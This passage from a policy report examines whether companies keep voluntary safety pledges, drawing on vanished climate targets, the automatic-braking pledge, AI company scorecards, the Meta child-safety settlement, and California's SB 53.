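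The researchers found no news coverage of any of the 320 disappearances. They may have missed some, because they searched for headlines containing words such as "fail", "miss" and "behind", which might not catch a report that a company had "scrapped" its target. But reporters would have had little information to work from, since none of the companies had issued a press release about the disappearance.

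Missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price, the number of environmental proposals from its shareholders, the tone of its media coverage or its scores from two environmental rating agencies, except that companies that missed an unambitious target got lower scores from one of the agencies. With only 88 failures, a small penalty could have gone undetected, but a large one would probably have shown up.

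Announcing a target, by contrast, brought a company better media coverage and higher scores from both agencies, though no rise in its share price. A company could therefore get credit for setting a target and lose almost nothing by missing it. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies that were later to set their first targets tended to have worse environmental records. They suggest that some of these companies had noticed nobody was checking and never meant to reach their targets.

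Two of the companies that made the news may have suffered for their honesty. In the days around the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected given the market's movements, and FedEx's did 4.2% worse. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases prove little, since share prices move for many reasons, but they are consistent with the earlier cost model, in which companies benefit from staying silent when detection is unlikely. Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish companies that own up more than those that say nothing.

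#### Which targets disappeared

The clearest warning sign that a target would disappear was falling behind early. Jiang and colleagues assumed steady progress, so a target running from 2011 to 2020 would be half complete in 2015. Companies whose targets later disappeared were significantly more likely to have lagged behind that schedule than companies that met their targets.

The counts that Jiang and colleagues published also allow some simple comparisons between groups of companies:

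| Group | Share that disappeared | Comparison group | Share that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-emission industries | 34% | Low-emission industries | 25% |
| Countries with less press freedom | 34% | Countries with more press freedom | 29% |
| Little media coverage of the company's emissions | 32% | More media coverage | 30% |
| Countries with mandatory environmental disclosure | 34% | Countries without it | 22% |

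The difference between industries fits the idea that companies drop promises that are hard to keep. Energy companies had the highest disappearance rate, about 39%, and only two reported a failure. The evidence on media coverage is much weaker, because chance could easily produce a two-percentage-point gap between groups of about 500 companies.

The result for disclosure laws is surprising, because one would expect companies to hide less where the law makes them report more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies in those countries are under more pressure to succeed, which makes dropping a target more attractive than missing it. They also suggest that companies elsewhere may report their successes less reliably, so that some of their "achieved" targets were misses.

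The higher disappearance rate in countries with disclosure laws may mostly reflect some other difference between American and European companies. The rate was about 22% for American companies and 35% for those in the European Union, almost the same as the rates for countries without disclosure laws and countries with them, respectively. None of these associations shows what caused a target to disappear. They also overlap, because an energy company in a country with disclosure laws counts towards two of the higher figures.

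Companies in countries with a freer press met more of their targets, reported fewer failures and had fewer targets disappear. This doesn't fit the cost model very well, because if closer scrutiny mainly turned silent withdrawals into admitted ones, those companies should have reported more failures. But countries with a free press differ from others in many ways, so this is only weak evidence against the model.

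Falling behind early is the most likely of these predictors to apply to safety promises. A company that is far behind schedule has the same reason to stop mentioning its promise whether it promised to cut emissions or to build a tool for parents. But outsiders can use this warning sign only if the company publishes its progress, and OpenAI, for example, never said how much of its promised computing power it had delivered. The industry result should also apply in a general form, with expensive safeguards disappearing more often than cheap ones.

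The comparisons between countries are less useful for technology. Many of the companies in this report work under the same national laws and face the same press, so differences in law or press coverage can't explain why one keeps a promise and another doesn't. The laws in those comparisons also covered environmental reporting, and a law that required companies to report the outcome of each safety promise might work differently.

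The overall rate of 31% is not a good estimate for safety promises either. Companies with 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP. Their promises also came with a number and a date, which most safety promises lack. The rate is still a warning that companies can drop promises on this scale, even precise ones, without anyone writing about it.

### The carmakers' pledge on automatic braking

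Carmakers selling in the United States did much better with automatic emergency braking, which detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. In September 2015, ten carmakers announced that they would make it standard but gave no date (Fortune, 2015). Six months later, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market agreed on a date. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body supported by insurers, brokered the agreement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency.

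Under the terms IIHS (2016) published, the carmakers would fit the system to virtually all cars and light trucks up to 8,500 pounds from September 2022, and to heavier vehicles up to 10,000 pounds from September 2025. "Virtually all" came to mean at least 95% of the vehicles a company built in a year. The system had to reduce a car's speed by at least 10 miles per hour in a test at 12 or 25 miles per hour, or by at least 5 in both tests. Each company wrote a letter of commitment, and the government posted the letters and the companies' yearly figures in a public file.

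Progress was slow at first. According to NHTSA's first yearly update, only four of the 20 companies had made automatic emergency braking standard on more than half of their 2017 vehicles. IIHS reported in *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) that ten companies had reached 95% by August 2020, but five were still below 50%. Eleven companies reported at least 95% in 2021 and never reported less than that afterwards: Audi, BMW, Ford, Hyundai, Mazda, Mercedes-Benz, Subaru, Tesla, Toyota, Volkswagen and Volvo. The table covers the other nine, using figures from IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

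| Company | Year to August 2021 | Year to August 2022 | Year to August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Nissan | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Mitsubishi | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Kia | 89% | 94% | 100% |
| Maserati | 72% | 71% | 96% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 60% | 75% | 99% |
| Porsche | 59% | 70% | 96% |
| General Motors | 58% | 73% | 98% |
| Stellantis | 43% | 96% | 96% (carried over from 2022) |

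All 20 companies therefore met the target for lighter vehicles on time. They also met the final target, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Stellantis was the last to meet it, by fitting automatic braking to every vehicle between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds that it built in the year to August 2026.

The monitoring had gaps. Companies supplied their own figures and could stop reporting once they reached 95%. Honda slipped to 93% the year after it reached the target, because of supply problems. The public knows this only because Honda kept reporting, whereas BMW and Tesla sent no new figures that year. The target also covered all of a company's vehicles together, so a company could meet it while neglecting its heavier models. By 2023 General Motors had reached the target for its whole fleet, although only 6% of its heavier vehicles had the braking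 system.

#### How far falling costs explain the result

Automatic braking was a fairly easy promise to keep, because carmakers already knew how to build it. When they made the pledge, many planned to use hardware and software already in other cars on the road, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Automatic Braking Pact for 2022 Will Alter System Development*. They still had to adapt the technology to hundreds of models. Volvo's lidar, by contrast, depended on software that nobody had finished.

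Braking systems were also cheap by the end of the pledge. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a much stricter rule, requiring cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The agency expected the rule to cost about $23 per vehicle, or $354 million a year, according to the GAO, the US government's audit office. That figure probably covers only improvements to a system that nearly every new car already had, so it doesn't show what a complete system cost in 2016.

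Low costs help explain why no company abandoned the pledge, but not why so many kept it at the last moment. Stellantis went from 43% to 96% in a single year, and General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche all passed 95% in the final year allowed. If falling prices had been the only cause, the rise would probably have been steadier. Carmakers tend to add equipment when they redesign a model, which could explain some sudden jumps, but hardly so many just before the deadline.

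General Motors' heavier trucks are better evidence that the target mattered. In the year to August 2023, the company fitted the braking to 98% of its lighter vehicles, which had their own target, and to 6% of its heavier ones, which did not. Heavy trucks may be harder to equip, but Ford had fitted the braking to 78% of its heavy trucks.

The carmakers had other reasons to keep their word. IIHS and NHTSA both rate cars for safety, and NHTSA had announced plans to include automatic braking in its ratings. The pledge also offered an alternative to regulation, and NHTSA expected it to make automatic braking standard three years sooner than a rule could have. But the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, objects to the stricter 2024 rule, arguing that it will raise prices and cause more rear-end collisions. In November 2026 NHTSA said it wanted to move the rule's deadline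 from 2029 to 2031.

This fits the theory that companies volunteer for a modest measure to avoid a stronger one. Even so, the public got a useful safety feature years before any law required it. IIHS estimated in 2023 that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025.

All 20 companies had the same terms and all 20 succeeded, so nobody can tell from the pledge alone whether the deadline, the yearly figures or the low cost mattered most.

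### Scoring the White House commitments

Like the braking pledge, the White House commitments of 2023 have a fixed text and a fixed list of signatories, but they have no yearly figures. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to make up for this by scoring 16 companies, the original 15 signatories and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

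The team first broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. For each indicator, the team searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. They gave the company a 1 if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and a 0 otherwise.

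The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may have excellent defences against the theft of its model weights and keep them secret to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories also mostly don't develop their own models, so they had few weights to protect.

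The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published, not news reports or leaks, so that every company would control its own score. That is fair to the companies, but what insiders told Fortune about OpenAI's safety team in 2024 could not affect OpenAI's score. One indicator is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, and a company's own blog posts are poor evidence of that.

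The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information, but this doesn't show that joining makes companies keep their promises. Three of the 30 indicators concern sharing information with other companies or having a forum for it, so members probably earned some points just for belonging. They are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write reports.

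Since the study covers a single period, it can't show whether any company stopped doing something it had once done. But Wang and colleagues recorded the evidence for each of their 480 scores, so another researcher could repeat the scoring and look for scores that had fallen from 1 to 0. That researcher would need to check each change with the company. Someone who relied only on Anthropic's transparency page while the commitments were missing from it in 2025 would have concluded that Anthropic had dropped them, which it probably hadn't.

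Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done and what they would have done without it. The second part matters because a company can keep its promise and score well for work it was already doing, even though the promise made no difference.

### Tracking the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and anyone can see whether it did. That month, The Midas Project launched the Seoul Commitment Tracker to follow the signatories' progress. Borderline documents such as IBM's are still hard to judge.

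By June 2026, France's Mistral and China's Z.ai still had not published a safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Both had signed the Seoul pledge, Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu, and were about 16 months late. Unless they have publicly explained why, they quietly let their promises lapse. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no framework either, but they hadn't signed, so they broke no promise.

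### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, has graded AI companies since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas, from safety frameworks to whistleblower protection. They also sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

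The table gives the overall results, along with two of the findings about safety frameworks. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Grade | Score | Has published a safety framework | Has weakened a pledge to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | No | Not listed |
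| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | Not listed |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | Not listed |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | Not listed |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No | Not listed |

The grades measure more than how well companies keep their promises. They also cover matters such as military work, harm to users and scores on safety tests, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Changes in a grade are also hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, but in that time the institute added two indicators and a new expert joined the panel. Companies that publish little also tend to do badly, because the experts can only grade what they can see.

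Several members of the panel have warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights openly, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised.

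The finding that four companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause is more useful than the grades, because readers can check it against the old and new versions of each framework. The reviewers wrote that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had also retreated. They criticized OpenAI's clause about competitors, but OpenAI kept its rule about halting development, so its position changed less than Anthropic's.

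The four companies that weakened their pledges also have the four highest grades, partly because only a company that has promised to pause can weaken that promise. They make up 44% of the nine companies, but 80% of the five that had a framework to weaken. The fifth, xAI, didn't weaken its framework but had promised less to begin with, since the Index found no procedure in it that connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

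Neither percentage measures how often companies quietly abandon pledges, because the Index records that a pledge became weaker, not whether the company told anyone. Anthropic, for example, announced its change the same day. Using the Index to rank companies by broken promises would also put those that had promised the most at a disadvantage. To avoid that, a researcher would have to count each company's promises separately and record whether the company kept, openly withdrew or quietly dropped each one.

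## Promises backed by contract, regulator or court

Mistral missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework by at least 16 months, but nobody could fine it or take it to court for that because the Seoul commitments carry no penalty. With other promises, someone can force the company to keep them or penalize it for breaking them.

| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | What it has caught |
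|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party to the contract | A definite promise to them, a breach and usually a financial loss | Volvo's retreat from lidar |
| Consumer protection law | Federal and state officials, and sometimes customers | A claim likely to mislead ordinary people about something that matters to them | Facebook's privacy claims and Tesla's names for its driver aids |
| Court or agency order | The officials who obtained it | A breach of a written term | Facebook's alleged breaches of a 2012 order |
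| Law requiring a company to follow its own policy | Usually a single regulator | A gap between the published policy and what the company did | No publicly known penalty yet under California's AI law |

### Contracts

Luminar had a contract with Volvo, so it could claim damages when Volvo downgraded the lidar, while the pedestrians whom the sensor might have protected had no contract to claim under. Luminar also had to tell its investors about the dispute, which is how the public first heard of the change.

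Customers are in a better position than pedestrians, and Volvo compensated some of its buyers. But Instagram's users pay nothing and accept terms the company writes, and American courts seldom treat a general announcement as a contract with everyone who reads it. A warning that never appeared is also hard to value in money. Contracts work well for promises between companies, but they help the public mostly by accident, when a dispute reveals a change of plan.

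### Facebook's privacy promises

Consumer protection law can apply to a promise even when there is no contract. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

However, the law is aimed at false claims, and a broken promise isn't always a false claim. If a company sincerely announces a safety tool in May and cancels it in December, the announcement wasn't false when the company made it. The company faces more legal risk if it is still advertising the tool in January.

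The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It first obtains an order against the company and can then seek a fine if the company breaks the order, as happened with Facebook.

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking several privacy promises. Facebook had said it checked the security of apps that carried its "Verified Apps" badge, but according to the FTC it hadn't. Facebook settled without admitting the charges, and the FTC made its order final in August 2012. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how it protected users' information, and required a privacy programme and an outside audit every two years for 20 years.

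The FTC later alleged that Facebook began breaking the order within months. Facebook's privacy settings page had carried a warning that information shared with friends could also reach the apps those friends used. Facebook removed the warning four months after the order became final, but kept sharing the information. In 2014 it announced that it would stop apps from collecting data about users' friends. The FTC said the company privately let dozens of developers continue, some until June 2018.

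The audits didn't stop this. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed data on millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The scandal broke in March 2018 because a former employee of the consultancy talked to reporters, and the press coverage prompted the FTC to investigate. The FTC's order made a large penalty possible.

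In a July 2019 settlement with the FTC, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of the previous year's revenue, and to set up a privacy committee of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify the company's compliance every quarter and faced personal penalties for a false certificate. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the deal because they thought it too lenient. Shareholders then sued Facebook's leaders, alleging among other things that the company had accepted the fine to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. A former director, Jeffrey Zients, denied this in court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg and Meta reach settlement seeking $8 billion*. The two sides settled in July 2025.

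### The states' case against Meta

State attorneys general can often seek fines for a first offence. California, for example, can ask for up to $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted one violation for each of a million young users, the fine could reach $2.5 billion. This is why the sums at stake were so large when states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over child safety in 2023. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) cites roughly $200 billion as the total penalties four states were seeking.

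According to Calvert, the states accused Meta of making deceptive statements about the risks of its platforms, using features that induced compulsive use in minors, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Only the first accusation depends on what Meta had told the public. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took their consumer protection claims to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026.

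#### What the documents revealed

A lawsuit gives officials the right to demand a company's internal records, a right that testers and reporters don't have. Some of the most revealing evidence concerned "Take a Break", the Instagram reminder that Fairplay's testers couldn't find in 2025.

When Instagram introduced the tool in 2021, its head, Adam Mosseri, wrote in a blog post that "more than 90%" of the people who used it kept it on. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) cites an internal document showing that 1.8% of teenagers used it at one point. If both figures held at the same time, about 16 of every 1,000 teenagers turned the tool on and kept it on. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed the lower figure and that parents had no way to know it.

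Mosseri's statistic may well have been accurate, so a fact-checker could have confirmed it and still missed the problem. Scenario testing would not have revealed the problem either, because the tool existed and worked in 2021.

George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, testified that the team had wanted the reminder turned on automatically for younger teenagers. Managers refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", meaning that people might use the app less. He also said he had been told that his team existed mainly to protect the company in future lawsuits. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports his testimony and quotes a document that the states' lawyers showed the jury. One passage said "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine" and that the company sometimes complied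 "in the most minimal or literal way possible". Instagram's director of product design said he didn't remember whether he had written the passage.

Volichenko's account is direct evidence that Meta held back a safeguard because it reduced the time people spent on the app, whereas the failure rates of Instagram's tools were only indirect evidence. But he is one former employee who left unhappy, and Mosseri complained that lawyers were picking small bits out of much larger documents. Mosseri also said the low uptake was "entirely moot" by late 2024, when Instagram made the reminder the default for all teen accounts. That change supports Meta's claim that it had merged the old tool into a newer one rather than dropping it. A lawyer for Colorado pointed out that Meta made the change only after the states had sued.

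The trial ended in its second week, so the jury never decided how much weight the documents deserved.

#### How much Meta will pay

Meta and the states reached a settlement on 26 August, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The widely reported figure of $17 billion is a maximum. Totals also differ because Meta's own figures include a separate deal with Texas for about $1 billion.

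| | Guaranteed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| States in the main settlement | $12.1 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Meta's total, including Texas | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

The first row comes from the Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* and the second from Meta's announcement (2026). Meta will owe the rest only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make large payments of their own. Half of that amount depends on each company. The Daily Journal reported that the judge doubted this would happen, since neither company was part of the case.

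Meta will pay the settlement over ten years. The guaranteed part is about $1.3 billion a year, roughly a week's profit based on its latest quarter, when it made around $16 billion. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, called the amount "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow" in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. Still, it is far more than Facebook paid the FTC in 2019, and Meta also had to accept changes to its products.

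#### What Meta must now do

Under the settlement, Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and block them between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restrictions. It must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and hire an independent auditor who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. These terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta has six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so testers can start checking for them around the end of February 2027.

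Meta must also maintain its existing measures for protecting teenagers from harmful content, which turns some of its voluntary promises into duties, and it may not make false or misleading statements about its safety features. If Meta again listed a tool that it had discontinued, the states could ask the judge to enforce the existing order without starting a new lawsuit. They would first have to find out that the tool was gone, and audits like Fairplay's would help them do that.

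The settlement has gaps as well. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night-time block. Meta disclosed this exception, but the attorney general's summary leaves it out. The judge worried about ways around the controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them, but said she wouldn't prolong the litigation "for a tweak". The auditor will report yearly for five years, although most of the terms last for ten. Unless other companies join, the time limit and night-time block also last only five years, so Meta could end them after about 2031 without breaking the agreement.

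The states obtained specific promises from Meta that legislators had failed to get. Some critics object that the government could never have imposed the promised limits by law, because they restrict what young people can say and read. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that the deal was imperfect but included many protections her group had long sought.

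### OpenAI's terms with Delaware and California

OpenAI made some enforceable promises without losing a lawsuit. It was founded as a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities. When it wanted to restructure so that it could raise money more easily, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to object. In October 2025 both agreed not to, on conditions that included these:

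- On safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI's new for-profit company must consider only its mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit keeps control of the company, and a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can order safeguards or stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to how it is governed.

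These terms matter much more than the word "safely", which OpenAI left out of its description of its mission in a tax filing a month later. The attorneys general can act if OpenAI breaks the terms, and OpenAI can't rewrite them on its own. But the terms mostly cover who makes decisions rather than what those decisions must be, so the safety committee could approve every release without OpenAI breaking them. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether directors ignored the shareholders' interests, because that depends on what the directors were thinking.

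### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes an AI company's own safety framework enforceable. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

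Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which should make them more likely to speak up.

SB 53 penalizes companies for concealing that they have withdrawn a promise, but not for withdrawing it openly. In the earlier cost model, a company with a 30% chance of being caught stays silent because its expected loss is 3.6 (0.3 × 12), compared with 4 if it admits the withdrawal. A fine of 2 for concealment would raise the expected loss from staying silent to 4.2 (0.3 × 14), so the company would do better to admit it. Even a much larger fine would not make the company keep the promise, though, because it could still withdraw openly at a loss of 4.

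The maximum fine may also be too small to matter. Gallagher compares the $1 million with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation and Anthropic's revenue, which was then approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If the attorney general found that a company had broken its own safety rules, the finding would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

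#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A month after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company had rated "High" for hacking abilities. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

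OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work on its own over long periods. It told Fortune that tests had shown no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, that its own experts had found none either, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who have both criticised OpenAI's safety work before, read the framework and found no ambiguity.

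OpenAI's defence has two weaknesses. The company wrote the sentence itself and could have included a second condition if it had wanted one. It also conceded that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so its finding that the model lacked that ability rested on indirect tests. But OpenAI disclosed the problem in its own report, which makes a charge of concealment hard to sustain. A court might also think that a company is entitled to explain the purpose of its own rule.

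No enforcement action over the model is publicly known. SB 53 made the dispute a legal matter, but only the attorney general can take it to court.

#### Anthropic's compliance document

Anthropic supported SB 53. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, the company published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The state could enforce this framework, while Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained a separate, voluntary document that the company could change freely. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" because it sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

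Two months later, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. It published its reasons, but SB 53 didn't require it to if the law applied only to the compliance framework.

When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it said that the document reflected practices it had followed for years, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. Companies may be more willing to experiment with ambitious safety rules if they don't risk a fine each time one doesn't work. But having two documents makes it easy to mistake one for the other. A reader who knew that California requires companies to follow their frameworks could reasonably have thought that the promise to pause was legally binding. OpenAI has also had a separate document for Californian and European rules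 since May 2026.

#### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The New York law allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Meta refused, but the AI Act behind it is binding on everyone. Signatories must send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office and report updates within days, so a regulator should hear about a change even if the public doesn't. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for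 one violation.

The American state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

### The White House accord of 2026

The Trump administration has taken a voluntary approach. In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with four commitments and no dates. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column of the table describes what an outsider would need to see.

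| Deadline | Promise | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A named head and a start date, since most of these companies already have safety staff |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and what it will examine |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The published roadmap |
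| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards themselves, or the auditor's confirmation |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check that the company is complying | A dated statement that the committee met |

The roadmap promise is the easiest to check, because the companies promised to announce the roadmap. A company could hire an auditor and adopt standards without telling anyone, so a lack of news on 1 January won't prove it broke those promises. The promise about the board committee is nearly impossible to break, because a company that never holds the meeting can say it aimed to.

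The accord also sets no deadline for finishing the audits, and it remains voluntary. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, limit what the auditor may see and never publish the results. Even PwC's audits of Facebook, which an FTC order required, missed the sharing of users' data.

Outside experts have had limited visible influence on AI companies so far. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) collected 449 evaluations of advanced AI models by governments, academics and testing organisations, and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company credited to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems privately or without naming the people who found them, so the true rate of neglect is probably lower. But a company can be just as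 vague about its own auditor's findings. The accord would be more useful if the companies had promised to publish each serious finding and their response to it.

### Whether companies will promise less

If a company can be fined for breaking a detailed promise but not for making a vague one, its lawyers will recommend the vague one. Privacy policies are a precedent. In the early years of the web, an American site that published no privacy policy was safer from the FTC than one that published a strict policy and sometimes broke it. Since 2004, California has required sites that collect personal information to post a policy and follow it, much as SB 53 does for AI. Many companies responded with long policies that reserved broad rights and promised little.

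Anthropic's compliance framework and Meta's refusal to sign the European code both fit this pattern. Fewer promises would be a loss, because even a promise that a company later drops can do some good. Holden Karnofsky credited Anthropic's old policy with making the company build stronger defences than it otherwise would have. If Anthropic had feared a fine in 2023, it might never have written that policy.

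But Anthropic kept making voluntary promises after SB 53 arrived, publishing and revising the Responsible Scaling Policy alongside the thinner document. Meta's settlement also counts against the objection, since Meta accepted precise limits, with hours and percentages, when the alternative was a trial that could have cost it far more. Companies promise more when someone else helps set the terms than when they write the enforceable text themselves and have nothing to lose by keeping it vague.

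Gallagher therefore wants an outside body to write minimum standards for safety frameworks, as an independent board writes the accounting rules for American companies. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom she quotes, has argued that leaving the details open is a strength of SB 53, because AI changes too fast for legislators to write the best standards into law. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, and points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark under which governments would set the goals and license private bodies to work out the methods, though no such body exists yet.

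Legislators could avoid much of the problem with a narrower rule that requires companies to announce when they withdraw any published safety promise, including one in a voluntary document, but doesn't penalise the withdrawal itself. Companies that meant to keep their promises, or to drop them openly, would then have little reason to promise less. SB 53 already includes a duty of this kind, but companies can avoid much of it by putting their stronger promises in a different document.
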